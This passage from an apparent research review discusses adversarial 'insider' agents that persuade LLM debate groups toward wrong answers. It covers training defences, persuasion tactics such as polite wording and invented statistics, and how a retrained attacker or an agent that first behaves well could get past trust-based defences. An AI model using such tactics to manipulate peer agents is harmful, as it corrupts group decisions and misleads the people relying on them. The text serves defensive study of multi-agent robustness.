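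These results don't rule out a trade-off between resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones, even though the training had no apparent downside. It rewarded agents for giving the answer they would have given without the insider, whether or not that answer was correct. The insider always defended a wrong answer, so the agents never practised responding to a persuasive message from it that was correct. They may have learned to distrust any member that argues in a similar way, including one that is correcting a mistake.

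Accuracy without an attack only partly tests whether agents accept good arguments. The score of 71.3% shows that training didn't make honest groups less accurate. But the honest agents all ran on the same model and probably made many of the same mistakes, so they had few corrections to offer one another. Agents that ignored their peers completely might have scored nearly as well.

A direct test would have the persuader argue for the right answer on questions that the trained agents first got wrong. Another test would add a more capable honest model to the group, as Nilayam and colleagues did. If agents trained against the insider benefited much less from the honest model than untrained agents did, the training would have protected them but also made them less receptive to good arguments.

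Ju and colleagues also didn't retrain the insider against the trained listeners, so it still chose its messages by predicting how the untrained model would respond. An attacker with transcripts from the trained group could update those predictions and might find arguments that work again.

Adversarial training may not work for every model. Huang and colleagues, who had tested polite wording and invented statistics, trained models on conversations in which the models had given way. GPT-4o-mini reached a resistance score of 98.6%, and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the Llama models stayed below 14%. The training method may explain the low Llama scores, since Tan and colleagues made a different Llama model highly resistant. Huang and colleagues measured only resistance, so a model could score highly by rejecting good arguments as well as bad ones.

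A developer can train a system to decide whose messages agents should read or trust, instead of teaching the agents to judge arguments. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) describes a selector that chooses which peers each agent reads in the next round, based on how uncertain the agents are and how inclined they are to consult one another. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents to recognise reliable peers and extract useful information from them. Both approaches could keep agents open to good sources but, like trust scores, they may fail against an adversary that behaves well at first.
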